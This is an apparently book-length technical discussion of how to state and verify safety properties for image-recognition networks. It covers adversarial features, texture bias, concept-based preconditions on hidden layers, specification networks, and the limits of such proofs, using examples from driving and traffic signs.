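Even a perfect method for separating features might find some that have no name because people cannot perceive them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f from images to numbers. With two categories, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, f is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is non-robust if tiny changes to the images, chosen to lower y·f(x) as much as possible, can stop that average from being positive. Ordinary training selects only for usefulness, so it does not favor a feature like "has ears" over an invisible pattern that predicts the label equally well.

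To show that such patterns exist, the researchers took each picture in CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, and picked a new category at random. If the new category for a picture of a dog was "cat", they changed the pixels very slightly until a trained network classified it as a cat, and then labelled it "cat". To a person, the altered pictures still look like dogs, ships and frogs, but with the wrong labels. Yet a new network trained only on these pictures classified 63.3 percent of ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 95.3 percent after normal training and 10 percent for guessing. The same method gave 87.9 percent on a version of ImageNet with fewer categories.

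The new network must have learned something from the tiny changes that also holds for real photographs, but what it learned is less certain. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features are closely tied to things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful these features are, because if they were useful, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples do not use such features and are instead blind spots of one particular network. Ilyas and colleagues had also allowed that adversarial examples could have other causes.

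If some of the features a network relies on have no name, even a complete list of its features would include some that nobody could use in a requirement. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that an explanation of such a network cannot be both faithful to it and meaningful to people unless training itself takes human concepts into account. This is one reason to build networks whose features have names from the start.

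### Shape or texture

Even when a feature has a name, the name may be wrong. According to a popular account, networks combine edges into parts such as wheels, and parts into objects such as cars. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) call this the shape hypothesis in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They tested it with 1,280 images that combined the shape of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's answers matched the shape 95.9 percent of the time, while ResNet-50's matched the texture 77.9 percent of the time.

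Geirhos and colleagues also report results for a network whose units never cover more than 9 by 9 pixels, far too few to take in the shape of most objects. Its top five guesses still included the right ImageNet category for 70 percent of photographs, compared with 92.9 percent for ResNet-50. But when they trained ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the style of random paintings, which made texture useless, it chose the shape 81 percent of the time, so the preference for texture came from the training data at least as much as from the design.

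Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the original result. In the mixed images, the texture filled the background as well as the object, and it often included pieces of outline. The people in the experiment also answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time from 800 photographs and measured how much of the original accuracy remained:

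| Change to the photograph | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut into 3 by 3 pieces and shuffled (overall shape) | 96.5% | 83.2% | 94.3% | 95.9% |
| Cut into 6 by 6 pieces and shuffled (local shape) | 76.3% | 27.6% | 61.8% | 75.8% |
| Fine detail smoothed away (texture) | 97.9% | 79.5% | 86.7% | 94.9% |
| Colour removed | 99.9% | 92.4% | 94.8% | 98.4% |

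On these figures, the older network depended mostly on local shape, such as the outline of a part, and CLIP behaved much like people. Shuffling also creates false edges between the pieces, as Burgert and colleagues acknowledge, so some of the drop to 27.6 percent may not be caused by missing shapes. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, add that this method does not fully account for fine texture. But ResNet-50 also shows a weaker texture preference on their own, cleaner images, scoring 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.77 on the 2018 images.

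The claim of a strong texture bias therefore looks overstated. But the newer results do not restore the shape hypothesis, because the older ResNet-50 kept most of its accuracy even when the object was split into nine shuffled pieces. Burgert and colleagues also found that networks trained on satellite images depended more on texture, and those trained on medical images more on colour. If a unit responds strongly to photographs of stop signs, the cause could be the octagon, the lettering or the red surface. An author who assumes it is the octagon may write a property that doesn't mean what they intended.

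### Looking for "stop sign" inside a network

A network that reliably slows down for stop signs must compute something that separates images with stop signs from most images without them. Kuper's description is right to that extent, and the probes suggest that such distinctions become easier to read in later layers. The variable an author needs may well be there, but it is unlabelled, so people have to supply labelled photographs and find the combination of units that matches the labels.

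The match will probably be imperfect. Even at the last block of ResNet-50, the probe misclassified about 31 percent of photographs, although the network had been trained on those categories. Recognising a single concept such as "stop sign" may be much easier than choosing among 1,000 categories, but, as with any trained recogniser, a verifier may find mistakes that a test on photographs misses.

The work may also have to start again whenever engineers retrain the network. Alain and Bengio point out that the units in two separately trained copies of the same design may have entirely different roles. When Bau and colleagues retrained AlexNet from different random starting weights, they found similar numbers of concept detectors each time, but a given unit did not necessarily detect the same concept. Järve and colleagues warn that the features found by sparse autoencoders can also change from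 one run to the next. By contrast, all 45 ACAS Xu networks have an input for the distance to the other aircraft, and retraining would not change what that input means.

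## Stating properties on a network's hidden layers

Even a rough reading of a late layer might be enough to state a property. The idea is to cut the network in two. Let e be the layers before the cut and h the layers after it, so that f(x) = h(e(x)). Let c be a condition on the activations at the cut that should be true when a concept, such as a bend in the road, is present. The property is then

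if c(e(x)) is true, then h(e(x)) is in Y

To prove it, a verifier does not need to analyse any pixels. It only has to show that

for every list of activations v in S, if c(v) is true, then h(v) is in Y

where S includes the activations of every image the property should cover. The verifier therefore only has to deal with the last few layers, which helps a great deal when the whole network has millions of units. What the proof is worth depends on how well c matches the concept and how the author chooses S.

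### Carrying a region from layer to layer

Huang and colleagues used hidden layers without naming any concepts. They started from local robustness and carried the region around an image deeper into the network. For example, suppose a single unit computes ReLU(2x) and the property covers inputs between 0.9 and 1.1, so the activation lies between 1.8 and 2.2. If the later layers give the same class for every activation between 1.7 and 2.3, the network gives that class for every input between 0.9 and 1.1. In general, a proof about a region in one layer also holds for a region in the previous layer if the deeper region covers everything the shallower one can produce.

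Their tool, DLV, searches a region in steps, raising or lowering some of the activations and checking whether the class changes. The search is exhaustive only if it cannot miss a change of class between two steps, which Huang and colleagues say is generally intractable to confirm. In one example, a small network classified points in a plane. DLV checked nine points in a square and found no change of class, although the square contained one. It found the change only after moving to the first hidden layer, where the steps were finer. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), later work could guarantee small enough steps with a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output can change.

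DLV could handle far larger networks than Reluplex, though it changed only a fraction of their units. In VGG16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, Huang and colleagues allowed DLV to change up to 20,000 of the 3.2 million units in the second layer. Changing 6,346 units made the network classify one photograph of a street sign as a "bird house", while DLV found no change of class for another photograph.

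The method assumes that a human observer would consider all the activations in each region close enough to the original to deserve the same class. Kuper questioned this in November 2016, in *Thoughts on “Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks”*, pointing out that beyond the input layer it would be "pretty hard for a human observer" to decide whether a list of activations is close to what it should be. Such a list can contain 3.2 million numbers, and people can't compare two of them the way they compare two pictures of a street sign.

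Her objection is weak when the region starts at the input, because people can judge the images there and a program computes the deeper regions. But in most of their experiments with images, Huang and colleagues started in a hidden layer and let the chosen activations change by fixed amounts, so nobody had judged the region. When DLV finds a change of class, it can often turn the activations back into an image for a person to inspect, and Kuper suspected that people would easily see the differences in some of these images. If DLV finds no change of class, there is no image to inspect, and the region may still include images that should have a different class.

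### A classifier for bends in the road

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, wrote a precondition that does name a concept. They studied a network from Audi that takes a camera image and computes the next point a car should drive to and the direction it should face. One requirement was that the network should never suggest steering far to the left when the road bends strongly to the right. They considered it practically impossible to express "road strongly bends to the right" in pixels, so they proceeded as follows:

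1. People label images according to whether the road bends strongly to the right.
2. A small classifier, which Cheng and colleagues call a characterizer, learns to predict these labels from the activations of a layer close to the output.
3. A program runs the training images through the network and records the lowest and highest activation of each unit in that layer.
4. A verifier searches these ranges for activations that the characterizer classifies as a bend and that make the remaining layers steer far to the left. If there are none, the property holds within the ranges.
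5. While the car is driving, a monitor checks every new image and raises a warning if an activation falls outside its range.

If S in step 3 included every possible list of activations, the proof would cover every image. But when Cheng and colleagues allowed every possible pixel value, the verifier always returned counterexamples that no camera would record, such as images without any texture. Taking the ranges from training data excludes most of these images, but the proof then applies only when activations stay within those ranges, which the monitor has to check. The training images came from one stretch of the A9 motorway in Germany, in different weather and different lanes.

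Even these ranges were often too loose. If two units each vary between 0 and 1 but always stay within 0.1 of each other, separate ranges still allow one to be 0 while the other is 1. So Cheng and colleagues sometimes also recorded the largest and smallest difference between neighbouring units, which the verifier and the monitor can handle as easily as the ranges.

With these additions, they proved that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the characterizer classifies the road as bending right. They could not prove that it never suggests driving straight on in that case, and they suspected that the network itself was at fault.

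For some concepts, the method failed at step 2. A characterizer for vehicles in the neighbouring lanes did barely better than random guessing. Cheng and colleagues explain that a network which reduces an image to a few numbers tends to discard information it does not need to compute them, so a layer near the output may no longer contain information about those vehicles. An earlier layer may still contain it, but then the verifier has more layers to analyse. If the information is missing because the network does not use it, that may itself be a safety problem, and no precondition on this layer can express it.

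### Patterns of active and inactive units

Geng and colleagues criticised small regions around training examples as overfitted, and proposed neural activation patterns as a precondition that needs no extra classifier. A neural activation pattern is a pair (A, D) of non-overlapping sets of units. An input follows the pattern if every unit in A is active, meaning that the sum going into its ReLU is positive, and every unit in D is inactive. The remaining units can be in either state.

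To find a pattern for a label, a program runs all the training images with that label through the network and calculates the share that activate each unit. It puts a unit in A if this share is at least δ, and in D if it is at most 1 − δ. δ sets how abstract the pattern is. At δ = 1, the pattern contains only units that are active for all of these images or for none of them. Lowering δ adds units, so fewer inputs follow the pattern.

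Geng and colleagues illustrate this with a network of six units that sorts 20 points into two labels. For label 1, with + for active and − for inactive, the states were:

| Number of points | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 | Unit 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | + | + | − | − | + | − |
| 2 | − | + | − | − | + | − |
| 1 | + | + | − | − | + | + |

At δ = 1, the pattern includes only units 2 to 5, and all ten points follow it. At δ = 0.8, it also requires unit 1 to be active and unit 6 to be inactive, because each is in that state for at least eight of the ten points. Only seven points follow the whole pattern. Different images can break a pattern at different units, so it can cover a much smaller share of the data than δ. Unit 4 is active for every point with label 0, so no point can follow the patterns of both labels.

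The same thing happens on a larger scale with the MNIST digits, for which Geng and colleagues used a network with four layers of 256 units. Adding up their counts for the ten digits gives:

| δ | Test images that follow their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern | Images of the digit 1 that follow its pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 of 10,000 | 208 | 1,124 of 1,135 |
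| 0.99 | 7,815 | 24 | 959 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 | 1 | 456 |
| 0.90 | 778 | 0 | 126 |

At δ = 0.99, Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, proved that the network classifies every input that follows the pattern for 1 as a 1, however far the input is from any training image. The proof covers all 959 test images of a 1 that follow the pattern. Marabou also proved that no input can follow the patterns of two different digits. At δ = 1, the patterns were so loose that an input could follow any two of them at once.

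A property can also combine a pattern with a limit on distance. Geng and colleagues took seven MNIST pictures that had counterexamples within a distance of 0.05. When they considered only inputs that also followed the right pattern at δ = 0.99, Marabou proved robustness at that distance for all seven, and at a distance of 0.3 for six. On CIFAR-10 it succeeded for three of seven pictures at a distance of 0.12 and δ = 0.9, though it had to rule out only one wrong label per picture. Patterns also make verification easier, because the state of every ReLU in the pattern is already fixed.

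The pattern for 1 is better described as a definition of what this network treats as a typical 1 than as a "reasonable machine-checkable definition" of that digit in MNIST, as Geng and colleagues call it. The program found the pattern by observing the network's own units, and the verifier then proved that inputs which produce this typical response receive the typical answer. The proof is useful because adversarial examples might have produced the same response but received a different answer. But a badly written 1 that the network mistakes for a 7 probably does not follow the pattern, so the proof does not cover it. The pattern also admits images that do not look like anything, which Geng and colleagues call "garbage images".

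*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) looks for the least restrictive pattern that still allows a proof, so the proof covers as many inputs as possible. For large networks it can only estimate such patterns statistically, because verifying them is still impractical.

### Concept directions from captions

An activation pattern corresponds to a whole label, but someone writing a property may want to refer to parts of an object, such as wheels or ears. Training a characterizer for each part would take many labelled images. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska et al., 2024) avoids most of this labelling by using CLIP, which converts images and captions into equally long lists of numbers that point in similar directions when an image and caption match. The paper finds a direction for "metallic" by averaging CLIP's lists for captions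 such as "a photo of a metallic object".

The network they wanted to check was ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, which sorted pictures into ten categories with 96.7 percent accuracy. Its last hidden layer also produces 512 numbers, but they mean something different from CLIP's. Mangal and colleagues therefore trained a linear conversion on images that they had run through both networks:

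z = M·w + d

Here w is ResNet18's activation vector for an image, and z is an estimate of CLIP's activation vector for the same image. The strength of a concept in the image is the cosine of the angle between z and the concept's direction q.

Their language, Con_spec, compares two strengths. One property requires that if the network answers "truck", "wheels" must be stronger than "ears". A cosine is not linear, but the comparison is

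z·q₁/‖q₁‖ > z·q₂/‖q₂‖

because the length of z appears on both sides and cancels out. The layer after the cut is linear too, so a solver needs only a few seconds per property. In this property the concepts are in the postcondition. It checks whether the network has plausible grounds for answering "truck", and would hold even if the network missed most trucks. The language can also express the other direction, for example that a picture with ears must not receive the answer "truck".

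Mangal and colleagues used the pictures' existing labels for 18 attributes to write 522 comparisons and check them on test images. For trucks and cars, the expected concept was nearly always stronger, except in comparisons involving "text".

The proofs were less successful. S was a box that ran from the lowest to the highest value of each activation among the pictures classified as trucks. These boxes contained counterexamples, so the team measured how badly each property failed. Splitting the trucks into 11 groups with similar activation patterns gave smaller boxes and smaller violations. The only boxes without violations contained a single point each, because their lower and upper limits were equal. Mangal and colleagues conclude that the properties hold only in small regions, much like proofs of local robustness. They often attribute the failures to meaningless points in the boxes rather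 than to the network.

The conversion from ResNet18 to CLIP went wrong for some pictures. CLIP correctly classified one of them as a plane, but ResNet18 classified it as a ship. CLIP's classifier also output "ship" when given ResNet18's converted activations in place of CLIP's own. The conversion can only use what ResNet18 computed, so the concept reading repeated the mistake of the network it was supposed to check.

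### Searching for broken rules

If a proof is out of reach, a search for counterexamples can still be useful. Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, proposed searching for images that break rules such as

red and octagonal → stop sign

Each concept on the left is a linear classifier attached to a hidden layer. Unlike Mangal and colleagues, the researchers can use a different layer for each concept, since a simple concept such as a colour may be easier to read from an early layer. They also doubt that CLIP's captions distinguish well between an octagon and a circle.

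An ordinary adversarial attack on a stop sign succeeds if the network no longer classifies the image as a stop sign. An attack on the rule "red and octagonal → stop sign" has fewer possible solutions, because the hidden layers must also still represent red and an octagon. An attack on the rule "not octagonal → not stop sign" can reveal another kind of fault, in which the network still classifies the image as a stop sign but its hidden layers no longer represent an octagon. An ordinary attack would miss this fault because the classification has not changed.

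To use standard attack programs, researchers give every statement a truth value between 0 and 1. An "and" statement can take the smaller of its two parts' values. For the rule "if red and octagonal, then stop sign", values of 0.9 for "red", 0.8 for "octagonal" and 0.3 for "stop sign" give 0.8 for the "if" part and 0.3 for the whole rule. The program then adjusts the pixels to push the rule's value towards 0. If it finds no counterexample, one may still exist.

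The 2025 paper contained no experiments. In a longer paper with the same main title, Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) retrained networks on the images they found and compared the results with retraining on ordinary adversarial examples. One test used German traffic signs on which they had pasted a small coloured rectangle that gave away the type of sign, so the networks could learn to rely on the rectangle instead of the sign. The table gives F1 scores on the original data. F1 combines missed and false detections, and a perfect score is 1.

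| Network | Before retraining | After ordinary attacks | After attacks on rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.522 | 0.965 | 0.965 |
| M3 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.296 | 0.861 | 0.881 |
| Vision transformer | 0.132 | 0.926 | 0.939 |
| VGG-16 | 0.689 | 0.988 | 0.993 |

Both kinds of retraining repaired most of the damage, and the rules added at most 0.02, which for ResNet-8 is less than the variation between training runs. When the normal traffic signs were attacked in the ordinary way, networks retrained on such attacks usually did better than those retrained with rules. The vision transformer, for example, scored 0.866 with the first kind of retraining and 0.689 with the second. Rules therefore seem to help a little against this shortcut, but they do not replace ordinary robustness training.

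Dankworth and colleagues also applied the method outside vision, to a language model that looks for security flaws in code, using a rule about memory operations that lack checks. Retraining on violations of the rule raised the model's average F1 score from 0.569 to 0.587, whereas retraining on ordinary attacks lowered it to 0.423. Scores varied by 0.04 or more between runs, so only the drop is at all clear.

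Dankworth and Schwalbe had warned that retraining a network might also spoil the concept classifiers attached to it. In the 2026 experiments, the concept classifiers stayed fixed while the networks changed.

### When the precondition misses the danger

All these methods read the concept from the network they are checking. That creates a problem whenever the network fails to represent the concept. Suppose that low sun hides a bend from Audi's network, so that the image produces much the same activations as a straight road. The characterizer reports no bend, the precondition is false, and the property allows any steering at all. The following cases are invented:

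| Road | What the activations represent | Characterizer | Steering | Property | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bends right | A bend | Bend | Right | Holds | Safe |
| Bends right | A bend | Bend | Far left | Violated | In danger |
| Bends right | A straight road | No bend | Far left | Holds | In danger |
| Straight | A straight road | No bend | Straight on | Holds | Safe |

The verifier can find the danger in the second row but not in the third. In the third row, the property holds only because its precondition does not cover an image that matters. This is called vacuous satisfaction. In the extreme case, a characterizer that never reports a bend makes the property true of every network, even one that steers badly.

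Engineers who verify computer chips have long known this problem. In 1997 Ilan Beer and colleagues at IBM reported that about 20 percent of properties held vacuously in the first verification runs of a new chip design, and that every such case pointed to a real fault in the design, the property or the assumptions. For chips, a program can check whether the precondition is ever true. This check is not enough for a network's hidden layers, because a characterizer may recognise thousands of bends in good light and miss all those in low sun.

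The characterizer probably misses many of the same bends as the steering layers, because both receive the same activations. If so, the proof is least likely to cover the bends where the network is most likely to steer wrongly.

Dankworth and colleagues considered judging networks by how often they obeyed the rules, but a rule gets a perfect score if its left side is never true. Networks that relied on the pasted rectangles could obey the rules very well without using the sign's shape or colour, so rule compliance became only a secondary measure.

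### The effect of missing 5 percent of bends

Complete blindness to a concept is fairly easy to notice, as with the characterizer for neighbouring vehicles. A small miss rate is more likely to go unnoticed. Suppose that 2,000 of 100,000 road images show a strong bend to the right, and that the characterizer misses 5 percent of these and raises a false alarm for 1 percent of the others:

| | Bend | No bend |
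|---|---|---|
| Characterizer reports a bend | 1,900 | 980 |
| Characterizer reports no bend | 100 | 97,020 |

The 980 false alarms make the proof harder to obtain, because the network must also avoid steering far to the left on those images, but they do not weaken it. The proof rules out this dangerous answer on 1,900 of the bends, but the network could still give it on all 100 that were missed. If a miss affects the whole bend and not just a single image, a car that meets 20 such bends a day would, on average, meet one a day that the proof does not cover.

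Cheng and colleagues propose a statistical guarantee that allows for such errors. If γ is the probability that an image shows a bend and the characterizer misses it, they say the safety claim holds with probability 1 − γ, provided the network steers safely on any bends the characterizer missed in its own training data. In the example, γ is 100 out of 100,000, so the claim holds with a probability of 99.9 percent.

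This figure is misleading because most images show no bend. A characterizer that never reports a bend would miss all 2,000 bends, so γ would be 2 percent and the guarantee would still be 98 percent, even though the proof would apply to no images. The share of bends the proof covers is much more informative, at 95 percent for the first characterizer and zero for the second.

### Bounds, monitors and labelled images

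Engineers can estimate an upper limit on the miss rate by testing the characterizer on new labelled images of bends. If it recognises all of 2,995 randomly chosen bends, they can be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than one in 1,000. If it misses 50 out of 1,000, the corresponding limit is about 6.3 percent. Both limits hold only if the test images are a fair sample of the bends the car will meet, including those in fog and low sun.

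But anyone who has 2,995 labelled bends can also run the steering network on them. If it never steers far to the left, the same calculation shows that it does so on fewer than one bend in 1,000, without a characterizer or a proof. The proof therefore doesn't improve the estimate of how often the network fails. But it covers all the bends the characterizer recognises, including rare ones and ones an attacker has altered, as long as their activations stay within the assumed ranges. The remaining danger can only come from bends the characterizer misses or from activations outside the ranges, so engineers know where to look for it.

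The monitor deals with the second of these. If snow or an unfamiliar tunnel pushes an activation outside its recorded range, the monitor warns that the proof does not apply. Cheng and colleagues recommend using such a monitor even when there is no proof, because unusual activations may reveal gaps in the training data. The monitor is much less useful when the network misses a bend whose activations resemble those of a straight road, since those are well within the recorded ranges.

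Labelled images are better suited to finding these misses. Engineers can report the miss rate separately for night, rain and low sun instead of giving one average, and state how many labelled examples satisfy the precondition, as Geng and colleagues do for their patterns. Mangal and colleagues try to prove only comparisons that hold for more than 95 percent of the training images. Such checks make an empty precondition easy to spot, but they depend on people thinking of the conditions in which the misses occur.

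Reading the concept from an earlier layer or a separately trained network would make the precondition and the steering less likely to fail on the same image, but it would also give the verifier more to analyse. Mangal and colleagues could have used CLIP's own image network, which had correctly recognised the plane, but they chose the conversion from ResNet18 because including CLIP's network would have made verification much harder.

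## Using a second network to say what the input shows

A classifier that reads a concept from a network's own hidden layers tends to miss the same images as the network does. One alternative is to train a separate network that takes the pixels itself and only decides whether the concept is present. Xie and colleagues proposed this in 2022 as "neuro-symbolic verification", and they call the second network a specification network. Let f be the network that drives the car and g a specification network that detects stop signs. The property they had thought almost impossible to state in pixels then takes one line:

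if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate"

The unreadable formula inside g takes the place of the condition that nobody could write by hand.

### One formula for two networks

A verifier such as Marabou turns every unit of a network into a constraint that ties its activation to its inputs. All the constraints for f together make up a formula, φ_f, which is true exactly when its variables have the values that f would compute. The same procedure turns g into φ_g. The solver then looks for an image x, fed to both networks, that satisfies

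φ_f and φ_g and g(x) = "yes" and f(x) ≠ "decelerate"

Any solution is a counterexample. It makes no difference to the solver which constraints come from which network.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an image has two pixels, each between 0 and 1. The network g outputs "yes" when G = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is positive, and f brakes when F = ReLU(x₁ − 0.2) is positive. The solver searches for pixel values that make G positive and F zero, and finds x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 1. If F were ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.9) instead, there would be no solution, because any image that makes G positive would also make F positive.

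The preprint's Theorem 1 contains a misprint at this step. It states that f satisfies the property if and only if the negated formula is "satisfiable", but if that formula is satisfiable, a counterexample exists. The word should be "unsatisfiable", which matches the explanation elsewhere in the paper.

### Small networks, mostly counterexamples

Xie and colleagues extended Marabou to accept several networks at once, which took little more than extra bookkeeping. They tried three kinds of property on handwritten digits from MNIST and on German traffic signs. Two of the properties had ten classes or settings each and the third had 200, which made 2,200 tasks across the two datasets and five repetitions.

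| Property | Digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| If g recognises class c, then f answers c | Counterexamples, apart from one timeout | Proved for all networks |
| If the image resembles the training data and f answers c, then f is confident | Counterexamples | Counterexamples |
| f and g give almost the same outputs | Counterexamples | Counterexamples |

The networks were tiny even for 2022. To prove the first property for traffic signs, the researchers shrank the images to 16 by 16 pixels. The classifier f had three hidden layers of 12 units, and g had three hidden layers of 5. The experiments showed, as intended, that existing verifiers can handle such properties, but they give little idea of what verifiers could prove about a network that could drive a car.

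The proofs for traffic signs are surprising because they cover every possible image, including static. Two separately trained networks would have to agree on any static that g classifies as a sign. Xie and colleagues suspect that the low resolution is responsible. But the property would also hold vacuously if g never output "yes", and they do not report how many signs g recognised.

The second property also differs from its description in the paper, where f must classify the image correctly and with high confidence. The formula requires only high confidence, so a network that classified every 3 as an 8 with high confidence would satisfy it.

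### Noise that the second network accepts

When the verifier finds an image on which g outputs "yes" and f does not brake, either network could be wrong. If the image shows a stop sign, f should have braked. But the solver can set every pixel freely, so it may well return static that g misclassifies as a stop sign, and f is right not to brake for static. Someone has to look at each counterexample before using it to retrain f, because training f to brake for static would make f worse.

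Xie and colleagues propose adding an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into fewer numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. An autoencoder trained on digits should rebuild digits well and other things badly, so the property can be limited to images that differ from their rebuilt versions by at most some ε. For digits, counterexamples found without this condition were often random noise, and none looked close to a real digit. The paper shows two counterexamples found with the condition, and both are much easier to recognise.

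But autoencoders can also rebuild inputs unlike their training data. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves this for simple linear autoencoders. Suppose the normal data are pairs of equal numbers, such as (1, 1) and (3, 3), and the autoencoder stores the average of each pair and returns it twice. It rebuilds (1000, 1000) perfectly, although this pair is far from all the data, but it turns (2, 2.4) into (2.2, 2.2). If the error in each number may be at most 0.1, it would accept (1000, 1000) and reject (2, 2.4), which is much closer to the normal data.

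Limiting pixels to a fixed range does not solve the problem, though it rules out values like 1000. Bouman and Heskes trained an autoencoder on the digits 4, 5 and 7, then searched for an image that showed none of these digits but that the autoencoder still rebuilt well. They found one with an error of 0.014, compared with 8.47 for the training image it rebuilt best. The problem did not appear in every training run, and in some it came and went as training continued. A verifier searches much as Bouman and Heskes did, so it may find such images whenever they violate the property.

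The autoencoder can also reject real stop signs that look unusual, such as ones covered in snow or stickers. If g misses 1 percent of real signs and the autoencoder rejects another 2 percent, the proof does not cover those 3 percent. A stricter limit excludes more static but also more real signs.

### From plain English to a verifier's query

A trained network can also help to write a property without being part of the formula. Elboher, Peleg and colleagues (2026), in *Talking with Verifiers*, start from requirements in plain English, such as that a bird should be "classified correctly even if its beak is occluded". For a given photograph, their program proceeds as follows:

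1. A language model extracts the object ("bird beak") and the operation ("occlude").
2. Grounding DINO, a detector that looks for whatever a text describes, draws a box around the beak.
3. The user approves the box or rejects it. If the user rejects it, the program stops and returns "unknown".
4. The program writes a query that lets the pixels inside the box change and requires the classifier's answer to stay the same.
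5. An ordinary verifier checks the query.

The language models, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, did well at the first step. They identified the object or attribute in 85 to 98 percent of requirements and the operation in 95 to 100 percent. Finding the object in the photograph was harder. The researchers tried two styles of description, each with a strict and a lenient confidence threshold for the detector, and judged the boxes by hand:

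| Description | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 23% | 55% |
| Short | 38% | 55% |

At least one of the settings found the right place in 83 percent of cases. A user could reach this figure by looking at all the boxes and choosing the right one, but a program would need some other way to choose.

The resulting query is still a local robustness query, with changes limited to the box. It covers only one photograph, so each new photograph needs its own box and proof. It also requires the classifier to keep its original answer rather than give the correct one. The bird classifier was right about 74.58 percent of the time, so for roughly a quarter of photographs the query would require it to keep a wrong answer, unless someone checked the label first. The box also only roughly matches the beak, since it includes some of the background. Elboher and colleagues plan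 to replace boxes with exact outlines.

Still, this use of a trained network is safer than putting g into the formula. The detector runs once, on a real photograph, before the proof begins, so the solver cannot search for strange images that the detector gets wrong, and a person can check whether the box is in the right place. The detector can also be as large as necessary, because the verifier never analyses it. However, this approach is less general, since g can in principle define stop signs for every image at once.

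In other natural-language pipelines, people choose between possible meanings. *Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025) describes a tool called REACT, in which a language model rewrites a requirement as several sentences in restricted English, each with only one meaning. The user accepts or rejects example situations in which the sentences differ until one sentence remains, which the tool then translates into logic. This addresses the kind of error found in the Planetarium benchmark, where a formula was valid but didn't mean what was intended.

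Mavridou and colleagues give the example of a NASA rover that must keep following a path until it reaches a traffic cone. The logical formula contains the terms "on path" and "cone encountered", which still have to be connected to camera images. A second tool, SemaLens, uses CLIP to connect them. A term counts as true if CLIP's similarity score for the image and a matching caption is above 0.4. Someone had to choose that threshold, and changing it changes which images count as showing a cone. Mavridou and colleagues propose a way to test and monitor a system, but they don't prove anything about the network that interprets the images.

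Related work has also moved away from proofs. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) takes the concept comparisons that Mangal and colleagues tried to verify and uses them for statistics and runtime warnings. *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026) does produce queries for a formal tool, after its language models filter out requirements the tool cannot check. But it works with models of ordinary machinery, in which the quantities already have names.

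### Who specifies the specification network?

People want to know that f brakes whenever the image shows a stop sign. The verifier proves that f brakes whenever g answers "yes". To get from the second statement to the first, one more is needed:

if x shows a stop sign, then g(x) = "yes"

This is a property of g, and stating it formally requires the condition on pixels that g was supposed to replace. A third network could supply that condition, but the same question then arises about the third network. By this regress argument, however many networks people add, the last one has been tested but not proved correct.

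The resulting proof holds only as far as some learned or assumed component is right. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that their method is sound only relative to CLIP's interpretation of the concepts. They check that interpretation statistically and would not attempt a proof about a concept that CLIP represents badly.

The proofs about ACAS Xu are also relative, because they assume that the measured distance to the other aircraft is right. But engineers can measure how far a distance sensor is usually off. If the error is at most 50 feet, they can widen the precondition by 50 feet at each end. The closest equivalent for g is to lower its threshold for "yes". g then misses fewer signs, but f must brake for more images that show no sign, and nobody knows how low the threshold must be to include every real sign.

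Learning the whole property from data doesn't avoid the regress either. *AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) does this for networks with a few named inputs, such as those that choose the quality of a video stream. A decision tree divides labelled examples into boxes, and each box becomes a property that requires the network's output to fall within the range of correct outputs found there. With 50,000 examples, a measured accuracy of 97 percent is supposed to guarantee at least 96.45 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

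However, this accuracy counts every example outside the box as a success. A property that covered 1 percent of the examples and was wrong about all of them would score 99 percent. The guarantee Cheng and colleagues proposed for bends in the road has the same weakness. The calculation also assumes someone chose the property before seeing the data, but Jin and colleagues measure accuracy on the same examples they used to produce the property.

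A specification network g should make fewer mistakes than f because its task is much narrower. It only has to recognise stop signs, so people can train it on many more of them and test it more thoroughly. But a narrower task doesn't make a sign in thick fog easier to see. The verifier also has to analyse g, which rules out the largest and most accurate recognisers, such as CLIP's image network.

Xie and colleagues suggest that a regulator could instead publish a reference network, and they name Germany's TÜV inspection bodies as a possible source. This would settle who is responsible for g and let people compare cars from different makers. Researchers could also look for mistakes in the reference network. But a manufacturer who wanted to pass could train f on the reference network's answers, and f would learn its mistakes too. The reference network would also have to be limited to narrow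 questions. When Xie and colleagues required two networks to give almost the same outputs for every image, the verifier always found a counterexample.

### When both networks miss the same signs

Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data from f, and preferably with a different design, to avoid systematic errors. How much this helps depends on how often the two networks still fail on the same images. If the property holds, f brakes whenever g outputs "yes", so g also misses every stop sign that f misses. The share of signs that f misses is therefore at most the share that g misses, and may be far smaller.

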